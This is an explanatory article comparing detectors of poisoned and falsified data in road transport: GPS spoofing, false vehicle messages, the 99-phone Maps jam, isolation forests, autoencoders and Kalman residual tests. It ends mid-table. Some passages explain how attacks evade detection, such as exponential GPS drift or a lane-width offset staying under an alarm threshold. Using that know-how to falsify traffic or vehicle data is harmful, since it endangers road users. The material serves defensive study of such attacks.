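# Detecting poisoned data in transport systems: learned detectors and traffic-model checks compared

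## What is poisoned transport data, and what should a detector do about it?

Road traffic management relies on data from vehicles, roadside equipment and travellers' phones. Traffic estimators are models that infer or predict queues, travel times and traffic volumes from these data. Signal controllers use the estimates to set green times, and navigation services use them to choose routes.

A poisoned record is a data record that an attacker has altered or added. Such records can make a traffic estimator wrong even if the attacker never breaks into the computer that runs it. Encryption and digital signatures protect records on their way from sender to receiver, but they don't help when the sender is the attacker. Wang (2023) points out in the doctoral dissertation *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* that a malicious or hacked vehicle can send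 false data while "following all communication protocols". A detector therefore has to judge from the content of the data whether real traffic could have produced it.

### Where the data come from

Wang sorts the data at risk by whether it comes from the vehicle's own sensors, roadside infrastructure, or messages between vehicles and their surroundings.

A vehicle can work out where it is using sensors such as satellite positioning (GPS), cameras, laser scanners and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Inertial sensors report many times a second, but their small errors add up, so the vehicle needs regular position fixes from GPS or a laser scanner to correct them. GPS spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite signals, corrupts the GPS fixes.

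Cameras, travel-time sensors and wire loops in the road surface record passing traffic. A traffic estimator uses their data to work out the length of the queue at a set of lights, and the signal controller uses the result. In their survey of the field, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban warn that sizeable errors in queue or volume estimates can cause bad signal timing and so more delay.

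Connected vehicles also broadcast their position, speed and braking by radio to each other and to roadside units (fixed radio stations beside the road). A signal controller that receives these messages can time its green phases to the approaching vehicles. In a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues, described in the survey, one vehicle sent false messages to such a controller while it was using them. This cancelled the benefit of the connected system and worsened traffic mobility by 23.4%.

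The three sources overlap in practice. Road authorities and navigation companies increasingly collect "crowdsourced" data, meaning reports from individual phones and vehicles, and use them like readings from their own detectors.

### What "poisoning" means

In machine learning, "poisoning" has a narrow meaning. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, uses the term for attacks on the training stage, when developers fit a model to data. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples. NIST calls it "evasion" when an attacker alters the inputs of a model already in use.

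Many transport researchers use "data poisoning" for both attacks on training data and attacks at decision time. Wang deliberately uses the term for every attack on transport data, arguing that attacks at decision time can also compromise a model. In a later survey, Wang and colleagues keep this broad meaning and concede "a little abuse of the terminology". Computer scientists can easily misread the results, because a transport paper on "defending against data poisoning" may not involve training data at all.

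Separating training-time poisoning from live falsification avoids the confusion. Training-time poisoning means falsifying the data used to fit a model, so that the model itself comes out wrong. For example, in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modify the training data of a model that detects lane changes, in simulation. Live falsification means falsifying data that a finished system is using to make decisions. GPS spoofing of a moving car and the false messages to the signal controller are both examples.

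A defender against training-time poisoning can usually inspect a whole batch of records before anyone fits a model to them, but a poisoned record that is missed keeps doing harm for as long as the model is in service. With live falsification, the defender has perhaps seconds to decide whether the readings are false, based only on those received so far. The system can often recover once the falsification stops, unless it has already acted on the false data in a way that can't be undone.

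### The 99-phone traffic jam

The best-known case of live falsification in road traffic was a work of art by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. His video, news of which spread in February 2020, shows a handcart full of smartphones moving slowly through the city's streets. Google Maps infers congestion from its users' phones, so many phones moving slowly along one street look like a jam. *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), the page that documents the work, says that a green street turned red on the map and the service directed cars to another route.

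Android Authority's interview with Weckert, *One year, 99 phones* (2020), says he used 99 phones with 99 Google accounts and 99 SIM cards, which he had borrowed or rented for a single day. Other people later reproduced the effect, in one case with as few as 20 phones. But the false jam was easily disrupted. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, the cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, and the street went back to normal when another vehicle using Maps drove past. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) adds that the jam appeared only when the street was otherwise empty.

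The 99 phones in Weckert's cart could create a false jam on Maps while reporting their true positions and speeds, because they really were moving along the street at walking pace. The error was inferring that 99 phones meant 99 vehicles. A check on any single phone's track would have found nothing physically impossible. The evidence against the jam came from an independent source, a passing car. Weckert had the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Maps showed a huge jam around a crowd on foot with no car nearby. The same pattern can therefore arise without an attacker, so a detector that recognises it has found an error in the map, which may or may not be an attack.

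Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, cite the cart as a model for more serious attacks on navigation, such as delaying emergency services. In their simulations the attacker adds an error to the travel time that drivers see for each road, which is again live falsification. They point out that drivers avoiding the false jam cause real congestion on other roads, which complicates detection because the data soon contain both the attacker's error and its true consequences.

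Weckert's jam disappeared with the cart, but the same records could do lasting harm if a traffic estimator later learned from them, which could happen in normal operation. Google explains in the documentation of a traffic data product that it uses aggregated data from Maps users to calculate current speeds and, over time, to build the historical patterns that define "normal" traffic for a given road, day and hour. Predictions rely more on this history for the far end of a long trip and for roads with few live reports.

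Suppose, with invented numbers, that an estimator stores a street's average speed at 5 p.m. over the last 20 working days. Traffic really moves at 50 km/h, but on five consecutive days an attacker with a cart lowers the recorded speed to 10 km/h. The stored average falls to 40 km/h. The estimator then predicts slow traffic even on days without the cart, until the last false day drops out of the average four weeks later. The live falsification has become training-time poisoning without any further action by the attacker.

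How long the harm lasts depends on how far back the estimator's data goes. Lau (2020) reports in *Google Maps 101* that Google changed its models during the COVID-19 pandemic to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks. A shorter window discards false records sooner but gives each recent record more weight. A single day with a cart, such as Weckert's, would probably have little lasting effect whether the window is short or long.

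### Shapes of a false signal

When an attacker falsifies readings from one sensor or vehicle, researchers commonly describe the attack by how the error changes over time. For example, a car might hold a steady 20 metres per second and report its speed ten times a second.

- In a single jump, one reading leaps to 27 and the next is back at 20.
- With added noise, the readings scatter between, say, 17 and 23 for a while, although the car's speed has not changed.
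- With a constant offset, every reading over some period is too high or too low by the same amount, for example 22 throughout.
- In a gradual drift the error starts near zero and grows: 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and so on.

Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2019), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, used these four shapes to test detectors of live falsification. No public set of connected-vehicle tracks with labelled anomalies existed, so they took the recorded speed of a real car in Michigan, simulated a second car following it, and added errors to the follower's position and speed readings at random moments. A jump added a random number to one reading, and noise added a different random number to each reading in a run. An offset added the same random number throughout, and a drift added an amount that rose or fell in a straight line from zero. No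 error lasted longer than 20 readings, or two seconds. Every detector they tried did worse as they made the errors smaller.

Drift has received particular attention because it can be stealthy. An attacker can keep each step small enough to resemble ordinary sensor noise while the total error becomes large. Wang describes FusionRipper, an attack that Shen and colleagues published in 2020. It targets vehicles that combine GPS with other sensors, starting with mild GPS errors and making them grow exponentially once they begin to compromise the combined position estimate. This live falsification succeeded more than 90% of the time against production-grade driving software. Two-second drifts in a straight line are a much easier test, so a good score on them is little evidence that a detector would catch an attack like FusionRipper.

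The four shapes have other limits as a description of attacks. Ordinary faults produce them too. For example, a loose wire or a weak battery can make readings noisy. The shapes also describe only one signal at a time, so none of them fits Weckert's cart, in which every signal was accurate.

### Two families of detector

A learned detector learns what is abnormal from training data. In the simplest case, developers give it records labelled as clean or attacked, and it finds a boundary between them. These labels are hard to obtain, and a boundary based on known attacks may miss a new one. Other learned detectors need only mostly clean records and flag whatever does not resemble them. Isolation forests, for example, identify records that are easy to separate from the rest. Learned detectors require no theory of how traffic behaves, but they depend heavily on what their training data contains.

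A model-based detector compares each measurement with the prediction of an explicit model. For a single car, this may be a vehicle motion model, which predicts the next position and speed from the current ones and sometimes from the vehicle ahead. For a stretch of road, it may be a traffic flow model, which relates the flow, density and speed of many vehicles and assumes that vehicles do not appear or vanish. A residual test raises an alarm when the difference between measurement and prediction, called the residual, is too large. The detector needs no examples of attacks, but ordinary sensor noise can trigger false alarms, and an attacker who can manipulate the model's inputs can shift the prediction along with the measurement.

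Some detectors combine the two families. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, for instance, calculated residuals from a motion model and then used a learned detector to identify the abnormal ones.

### Measuring a detector

Four counts describe how a detector performed in a test. The numbers below are invented: 1,000 records, of which an attacker has poisoned 50.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record | 40 | 10 |
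| Clean record | 20 | 930 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 73%. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm at everything. Accuracy, the share of records classified correctly, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. This detector's accuracy is 97%, but one that never raised an alarm would still reach 95%.

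A false alarm is an alarm raised on a clean record. Here the detector raises 20 false alarms on 950 clean records, or about 2%. At that rate, a detector checking a sensor that reports ten times a second would raise a false alarm roughly every five seconds.

In a vehicle, both missed attacks and false alarms can kill. Wang and colleagues explain in their sensor study that a missed attack lets false data into the car's path planning, while a false alarm may cause the car to discard a true report that the vehicle ahead has braked hard. In traffic management, a false alarm is more likely to waste staff time and reduce trust, and accidents and large public events create many opportunities for false alarms.

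The table does not include detection delay, the time between the first poisoned record and the alarm. If a drift moves a car's estimated position sideways by 10 centimetres per reading, at ten readings a second, a three-second delay allows an error of three metres, nearly the width of a traffic lane. A detector could catch every such attack and still be too late to prevent a crash. For training-time poisoning, the alarm only has to come before someone fits the model.

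### What follows an alarm

Raising an alarm is the first of three tasks a defence may have. The second is to identify the false source. If a car's GPS and laser scanner disagree, a detector may register the conflict without showing which is wrong. Wang counts this as a weakness of learned detectors that look only for inconsistency, because the car cannot switch off the attacked sensor without first identifying it.

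The third task is to repair the damage, and Wang finds that earlier transport research gave it little attention. One common response is to hand control to the driver, which is impossible in a driverless car. Another is to switch to the remaining sensors, but if the alarm came late, the vehicle's position estimate already contains part of the error and must also be corrected. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi replaced each suspect reading with the motion model's prediction, which gives the car a usable position for as long as the predictions stay accurate.

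Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a navigation service block crowdsourced data from untrusted sources and fall back on historical averages and trusted data. Trusted data comes from a source that the defender assumes the attacker cannot reach, such as a wired loop detector. The historical averages are safe only if no earlier attack has corrupted them. If poisoned records have already entered the history, the defender must find and remove them, then refit the traffic estimator.

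## How does a detector learn what normal data look like?

A learned detector is supervised if it trains on labelled records, and unsupervised if it trains on unlabelled, mostly clean ones. Developers often pick the clean records for an unsupervised detector, which is a mild form of labelling, so some researchers call such detectors semi-supervised.

Once in use, both kinds of detector score each new record and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

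### Learning from labelled attacks

To detect false speed reports from connected cars, developers can collect genuine reports, falsify some of them, and label every report as normal or attacked. The falsified reports are correctly labeled, so they teach the detector what an attack looks like and do not count as training-time poisoning.

The developers calculate a few numbers, called features, from each report. One feature might be the change in speed since the previous report. Another might be the difference between the reported speed and the speed implied by the car's last two positions. The developers then fit a classifier, a formula that turns the features into a score. The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it means adjusting the weights until attacked reports score high and normal reports score low.

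Many detectors use a classifier called a support vector machine. It places a boundary between the two groups of records, as far as possible from the nearest records on either side. A few records may fall on the wrong side, but each one adds a penalty. The basic boundary is straight, but it can curve if developers add a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are.

Developers set the threshold using labelled records kept out of training. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

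Supervised detectors can score very well on attacks they were trained for. *A Comprehensive Survey on Anomaly Detection Techniques in VANETs*, by Chowdhary, Balaji and colleagues, describes a 2020 detector for VANETs (radio networks formed by vehicles). The detector, by Gyawali and colleagues, reached 99% precision and 96% recall on simulated live falsification. It did particularly well on a crude attack in which a vehicle kept reporting the same position.

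### Drawing a boundary around normal records

As Szalai and Horváth explain in *RIFT* (2026), the one-class support vector machine learns a boundary that encloses most of the data and flags the points outside. It needs no attacked records to do this.

The score of a new record x is

α₁·k(x₁, x) + α₂·k(x₂, x) + … + αₘ·k(xₘ, x) − ρ

Here x₁ to xₘ are the training records that define the boundary, and k is the kernel, which is usually chosen so that it is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training finds the weights α and the offset ρ. A record that resembles enough of the training records gets a positive score and counts as normal, while one with a negative score falls outside the boundary. Developers can cap the share of training records that fall outside, which allows for a few bad records in supposedly normal data.

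The method can catch odd combinations of ordinary values. For example, a car may normally drive at 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres to the car ahead, or at 2 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres. If a report gives 20 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, each value is ordinary on its own, but the pair is far from every normal record.

### The isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, took a different approach. Their method does not describe normal records at all. It splits the data at random and measures how quickly each record ends up alone. The procedure for one tree is:

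1. Draw a random sample of records.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a split value at random between the lowest and highest value of that feature in the group.
3. Put the records at or below the split value in one group and the rest in another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each group until every record is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.

A record's path length is the number of splits it takes to isolate it. The forest consists of many such trees, and the detector averages the path length over all of them. It then converts the average path length E[h] into a score:

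s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n

The term c(n) is a typical path length for a sample of n records. Including it makes scores from small and large samples comparable. A record with a path of this length scores 0.5, and shorter paths push the score towards 1. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold.

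In an invented example, four cars on the same street report speeds of 10, 48, 50 and 52 km/h, and the report of 10 is false. The first split falls somewhere between 10 and 52. Any split below 48 isolates the false record, and that range covers 38 of the 42 km/h, so the first split isolates it about 90% of the time. If the first split falls at 30, for example, the false record is already alone. A second split at 49 then isolates the report of 48, and a third at 51 separates 50 from 52.

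Other trees would split elsewhere. For records with a single feature, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average path length over an unlimited number of trees. Each gap between neighbouring records contributes its width divided by the distance from the record in question to the far end of the gap. For the false record, the average is 38/38 + 2/40 + 2/42 = 1.10. With four records, c(4) is 2·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 6/4 = 2.17, so the score is 2^(−1.10/2.17) = 0.70.

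| Reported speed | Path length in the tree above | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (false) | 1 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 48 km/h | 2 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 50 km/h | 3 | 2.95 | 0.39 |
| 52 km/h | 3 | 2.40 | 0.46 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the false record and no other.

The method works less well when false reports are close together. By the same formula, adding a second false report of 12 km/h raises the average path length of the report of 10 from 1.10 to 2.04. The true reports average between 2.4 and 3.0, so the false ones no longer stand out much. Zheng and colleagues proved that the distance needed to detect a cluster of false records at the edge of the data grows with the square of the number of false records. Simon Weckert's 99 phones would have formed such a cluster. On an otherwise empty street they would have been the majority, and the passing car would have been the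 easiest record to isolate. Drawing a small sample for each tree helps somewhat, because fewer members of a cluster end up in the same tree.

False records between two normal groups are also hard to isolate, because they need at least one split on each side. Suppose two cars in a queue truthfully report 10 and 12 km/h and two moving cars truthfully report 48 and 50. A false report of 30 then takes 2.2 splits on average to isolate, only slightly fewer than the 2.4 for the true report of 10.

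Even a single false record at the edge is certain to have the shortest average path only if it lies far enough out. The required distance is the widest gap between neighbouring normal records, multiplied by the ratio of that gap to the narrowest one. In nearly all of the more than 930,000 features that Zheng and colleagues checked from public datasets, this ratio was at least √(n + 3), where n is the number of records in the sample. For 256 records the ratio would be at least 16, so the guarantee would cover only values that lie out by at least 16 times the widest gap. The method often catches closer values, as it did in their small tests, but an attacker who makes modest changes may stay undetected.

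An isolation forest also treats each record separately, ignoring their order. To apply it to a moving car, developers first have to calculate features that reflect the car's recent history. Wang, for example, later used it to detect GPS spoofing, with features calculated from roadside measurements.

Recent work has explained the method better and made it more stable. The exact formula from 2025 holds only for data with one feature. Zheng and colleagues found that it fails even for four records with two features. Szalai and Horváth replaced the random splits with a fixed network that connects all records using the shortest total length, and applied the same ratio of gap to distance. Their method was about as accurate as an isolation forest on standard benchmarks, and a version for large datasets gave steadier results from run to run. Neither study tested attacks on traffic data.

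### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Developers train it on normal data to make the rebuilt record as close as possible to the original. The network learns regularities in normal data, which let it rebuild details that the compressed numbers leave out. It rebuilds an attacked record poorly if the record breaks these regularities. The detector uses the difference between the original and rebuilt records, called the reconstruction error, as its score.

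Suppose each record holds two speeds for the same car, one from its wheels and one from GPS. The two are normally almost equal, so a network that can keep only one number might keep their average and use it as its estimate of both.

- Speeds of 20.0 and 20.2 metres per second come back as 20.1 and 20.1. The mean squared error is 0.01.
- If an attacker raises the GPS speed to 27, then 20 and 27 come back as 23.5 and 23.5. The error is 12.25, and the detector raises an alarm.
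- If the attacker raises both speeds to 27, both come back as 27. The error is zero, and the detector misses the attack.

Real autoencoders learn far more complicated regularities, but they too overlook falsified data that respect everything they have learned.

Sabour, Rao and Ghaderi (2021), in *DeepFlow*, tested a related detector on simulated traffic in Calgary. They trained an autoencoder on 6,660 normal vehicles and then compared the compressed tracks of vehicles travelling together. The test covered 16,320 vehicles and included 1,020 cases of a vehicle driving too fast or too slowly. The detector reached an F1 of 78%, higher than an isolation forest's score. However, the abnormal vehicles really did drive that way, with no live falsification or training-time poisoning, so the experiment shows only that the method can find unusual driving.

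### With and without labels on the same tracks

A self-driving car uses the recent tracks of nearby vehicles to predict where they will go. An attacker who slightly alters one of these tracks can make the prediction badly wrong. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) built a supervised and an unsupervised detector to detect this falsification of live data, and tested both on the same data.

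The researchers used recorded tracks from two public collections. Argoverse 1 contains more than 30,000 scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh, and Argoverse 2 has longer, more complicated scenes from six cities. Each track had 20 positions over two seconds. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction model, and they searched for small changes to the tracks that would mislead it. In "random" attacks, the predicted path was wrong by more than 5 metres on average, in any direction. In "lateral" attacks, it was more than 1.5 metres off to the side. The altered tracks look very close to the originals.

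Both detectors begin with a neural network that turns the track, the road map and the surrounding vehicles into 128 features. The researchers trained this network on ordinary trajectory prediction.

The supervised detector then uses contrastive learning. A second network reduces the 128 features to 32 numbers, and training makes the results for normal scenes similar to each other and unlike those for attacked scenes. For two normal scenes nᵢ and nⱼ and attacked scenes a₁ to a_M, training minimises

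−log [ exp(nᵢ·nⱼ/τ) / ( exp(nᵢ·nⱼ/τ) + exp(nᵢ·a₁/τ) + … + exp(nᵢ·a_M/τ) ) ]

The dot products measure similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The expression is close to zero when nᵢ resembles nⱼ much more than it resembles any attacked scene. A support vector machine then classifies the 32 numbers.

The unsupervised detector is an autoencoder trained on normal tracks. It compresses each scene to ten numbers. Three describe whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right, one describes how closely it follows the vehicle ahead, and the other six have no preassigned meaning. A high reconstruction error triggers an alert.

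Jiao and colleagues compared these detectors with two simpler ones, a support vector machine trained on labelled accelerations and a one-class support vector machine trained on the tracks alone. The table gives each detector's ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked track scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

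| Detector | Labels | Argoverse 1, random | Argoverse 1, lateral | Argoverse 2, random | Argoverse 2, lateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Yes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction | No | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Labels clearly helped, but the choice of features mattered at least as much. The reconstruction detector, trained without labels, beat the support vector machine trained with them because it used information about the road and the other vehicles. The one-class support vector machine did little better than guessing.

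The advantage of labels looks larger when measured by PR AUC, which reflects false alarms because it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. For random attacks on Argoverse 2, the contrastive detector scored 0.87 and the reconstruction detector scored 0.47. The paper also reports F1 at a fixed recall of 80%, but one of these values, 0.99, is impossible because even perfect precision would give an F1 of only 0.89 at that recall.

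### A generative network for cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. An attacker could disturb it just enough to cause congestion but not a crash. Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, trained a generative adversarial network to detect such attacks.

This method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial vehicle tracks, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from normal tracks. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The generator can then produce realistic normal tracks, each with a speed, an acceleration and a gap to the vehicle ahead at every moment.

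To check a new track, the detector searches for the random numbers that make the generator's output most similar to it. The score is a weighted sum of two differences, one between the new track and the generated one, and the other between the features that the discriminator calculates from each. An attacked track should score high because the generator has learned to produce only normal tracks. The researchers set the threshold with normal tracks that they had not used for training.

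They simulated 20 vehicles on a ring road, in one example with ten cruise-control cars, and attacked half of the cruise-control cars in one of three ways:

- Random disturbances changed the car's acceleration commands.
- Random errors falsified its measurements of the gap and relative speed.
- A delay of one second held back those measurements.

Only the second attack is live falsification in the strict sense, because the first changes commands instead of data and the third delivers true data too late. All three affect a finished system, and the researchers did not poison the detector's training data.

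With two seconds of data, the detector had a recall of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, and a precision of 78%. Precision was highest, at 85%, with six seconds of data. An autoencoder also had a recall of 1.00, but its precision was only 56%. An earlier generative network by the same group, with a different internal design, had a precision between 62% and 67%.

These results come with many false alarms. The reported accuracy of 86% is consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and attacked tracks. If the test was split that way, the detector flagged about 28% of the normal tracks, and the autoencoder flagged almost 80%.

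The attacks may also have been less subtle than the title suggests. The researchers drew the disturbances from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5. Even if 5 is the variance rather than the standard deviation, the typical disturbance to the acceleration was about 2.2 metres per second squared before the simulation applied its physical limits, while the cruise-control model's maximum acceleration was 0.6. Perfect recall on these attacks is therefore little evidence that the detector would catch a slow, careful drift.

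### Forecasting a line of cars

A detector can also learn to forecast normal movement and score each record by the forecast error. Lebaku, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, did this for ten simulated cars on a single-lane road. Their detector uses only the cars' positions. It forecasts the next five seconds from the last 15 and adds up the errors over all cars and seconds. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of these totals on normal data. About 5% of normal forecasts will have errors above such a threshold, so a detector that runs once a second would raise a false alarm roughly every 20 seconds.

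The researchers simulated attacks that falsified, in real time, one car's measurement of the gap to the car ahead. One attack made the measured gap ten times its true size, another made it fluctuate at random, and a third made it shrink gradually. The attacked car sped up and slowed down in response.

They compared forecasts from a random forest, whose trees learn to predict a value instead of isolating records, and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The random forest's forecasts were off by 5.7 metres on average and the LSTM's by 82 metres. Yet the LSTM had the better R², a standard measure of fit, at 0.9998. R² is misleading here because an error of 82 metres is tiny compared with the 30-kilometre range of the positions. The cars drove at about 10 metres per second, so a forecast that they would all stand still would have been off by only about 30 metres.

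Lebaku and colleagues conclude that both models detect anomalies well, but they report no precision or recall for the attacked tracks. Their study shows that a random forest can forecast the movement of simulated cars from position alone, but not how many attacks it would catch.

### Three common criticisms

Wang raises three objections to learned detectors: labelled attacks are scarce, a detector may miss attacks unlike those in its training data, and an alarm may not show which sensor is reporting false data.

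The objection that labels are scarce is sound. Each of the three studies of attacks on vehicles described above had to create its own attacks, by calculation or simulation. Unsupervised training largely removes the problem, but developers still need known anomalies to test the detector. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies a neural-network version of the isolation forest to real driving data to find hazardous situations. The data had no labels, so the evaluation relied on a substitute set of anomalies.

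Normal data can be scarce too. Sabour and colleagues point out that weather, roadworks and traffic load change how people drive. A detector trained on dry summer days may raise false alarms when it snows. Developers therefore need a large, varied set of normal records, and they must trust that no attacker has poisoned it.

**New attacks.** Szalai and Horváth also warn that supervised models tend to fit known anomalies too closely and miss others. Jiao and colleagues tested this by training supervised detectors only on lateral attacks and then testing them on random ones. The contrastive detector's ROC AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and its PR AUC from 0.86 to 0.75. The ROC AUC of a supervised detector with a simpler set of compressed features fell from 0.86 to 0.58, close to guessing. The reconstruction detector's ROC AUC stayed at 0.81 because it had not trained on any attacks.

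The objection holds for some supervised detectors much more than for others. The best supervised detector still beat the unsupervised one on an attack it had not been trained on. But the test was fairly easy, because the researchers generated both kinds of attack with the same optimisation method. A new attack might differ more from the training attacks.

Unsupervised detectors only partly resolve this objection. They can catch an attack that nobody foresaw if it makes the data look unusual, but they have no advantage against an attacker who closely imitates normal data. In this comparison, their generality also came with lower accuracy on known attacks.

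Unsupervised training does not solve the problem of identifying an anomaly's source. The forecasting detector of Lebaku and colleagues adds up the errors of all ten cars, so an alarm does not show which car is affected. The detector of Li and colleagues scores each car separately, but its score combines speed, acceleration and gap, and it cannot distinguish a false measurement from a manipulated command.

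Keeping the errors separate would help, but it would not always be enough to find the false reading. Cars react to the car ahead, so a false reading in one car soon disturbs the movement of those behind it. It can be just as hard to tell which sensor within a car is wrong. In the autoencoder example, the true wheel speed of 20 and the false GPS speed of 27 both differ by 3.5 from the rebuilt value of 23.5, so the errors show only that the two speeds disagree.

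A supervised detector could learn to identify the attacked sensor if its labels named that sensor, but developers would need examples of attacks on every sensor. Without such labels, the car needs another estimate of its speed that the attacker has not influenced.

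## How can a vehicle motion model expose a false measurement?

A vehicle motion model can give a car the third estimate it needs when two of its sensors disagree. A GPS reading far from the model's prediction is suspicious, but both the reading and the prediction contain ordinary errors, so a detector has to estimate how large a difference is normal. Detectors for single vehicles commonly use a Kalman filter for this. All the attacks in this section are live falsification.

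### One cycle of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as a car's position, by combining predictions with noisy measurements. It also keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty. Wang describes a common arrangement in which inertial sensors report ten times a second and GPS once a second. One cycle has five steps:

1. The filter takes the last estimated position and adds the movement that the inertial sensors have measured since. The uncertainty of this prediction grows with every step.
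2. A GPS reading arrives.
3. The filter subtracts the predicted position from the GPS position to get the residual, which textbooks also call the innovation.
4. The filter calculates how large the residual would normally be. Along one axis, its variance S is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the GPS reading.
5. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the GPS position. The fraction, called the gain K, is the variance of the prediction divided by S.

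Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction has a variance of 1 square metre and the GPS reading a variance of 3. Then S is 4, so the residual has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the gain is 1/4. If the GPS position is 2 metres ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate forward by half a metre. The update reduces the estimate's variance to 0.75. If errors in the inertial sensors add 0.25 before the next GPS reading, the variance returns to 1 and the next cycle uses the same gain.

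When the filter tracks several quantities at once, it uses matrices instead of these single numbers. Tracking a turning car also requires an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the curved motion with a straight line at each step.

Inertial sensors can sometimes be attacked remotely, although Wang assumes they are safe because they do not depend on signals from outside the car. In an experiment by Trippel and colleagues, cited in the sensor study by Wang and colleagues, sound waves caused an accelerometer to give false readings.

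A Kalman filter cannot detect false readings on its own, because it uses every reading, however strange, and only limits its weight. In the example above, a GPS error of 100 metres would move the estimate by 25 metres. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) studied a cruise control system whose filter tracks the car's own speed. They proved that the system tolerates false speed readings only up to a limit, which depends on the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. Beyond that limit, the car may accelerate when it should not, and possibly crash.

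### Testing the residual

To turn the filter into a detector, developers test each residual before the update. The test squares the residual and scales it by its expected variance:

q = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the residual as a vector and S is its covariance matrix. If the errors along the two axes of a map are independent, this becomes

q = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the residual along each axis. A residual of one standard deviation on both axes scores 2.

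If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, q follows a chi-square distribution whose average is the number of measured quantities, which is 2 for a position on a map. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to choose the threshold for any rate of false alarms. In two dimensions, their formula gives a threshold of −2·ln(A), where A is the share of clean readings that trigger an alarm, or 5.99 for A = 5%.

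With a standard deviation of 2 metres on each axis, a residual of 4 metres along one axis scores (4/2)² = 4, which is below the threshold of 5.99, so the reading passes. Only a residual above 4.9 metres would trigger an alarm. Wang tested detectors with a constant offset of 4 metres because that is roughly the width of a lane. A car could therefore report that it is in the wrong lane without triggering an alarm.

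An attacker who adds 4 metres to a GPS reading cannot count on avoiding an alarm, because ordinary noise will make the residual larger or smaller. With normally distributed noise, the first such reading would trigger an alarm about 42% of the time.

Wang calls q the "normalized estimation error squared" (NEES), but the formula uses the measurement and the prediction, so q is what most textbooks call the normalised innovation squared (NIS). They use NEES for a different statistic. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023) explain the difference in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*. NEES compares the filter's estimate with the true state, so developers can calculate it only in simulation or with an outside reference. NIS needs only the measurement and the prediction, both of which a moving car has.

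Chen and colleagues also show that q follows the chi-square distribution only if the filter's noise settings are correct. In one example, they gave a filter clearly wrong settings, and q still averaged 2, as it should with correct settings. Only the spread of its values differed. Developers who check only the average may therefore choose a threshold of 5.99 and get a false alarm rate other than 5%.

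### Adding up small excesses

The chi-square test looks at one reading at a time. It ignores a long run of scores that are all slightly too high, and it can mistake a single noisy reading for an attack. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with both problems by keeping a running total:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + qₖ − b)

After each reading, the detector adds the new score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance b. The total cannot fall below zero. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

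In the invented run below, b is 3 and τ is 5. The attack begins with the fourth reading.

| Reading | Score q | Running total C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 (clean) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (clean) | 0.8 | 0 |
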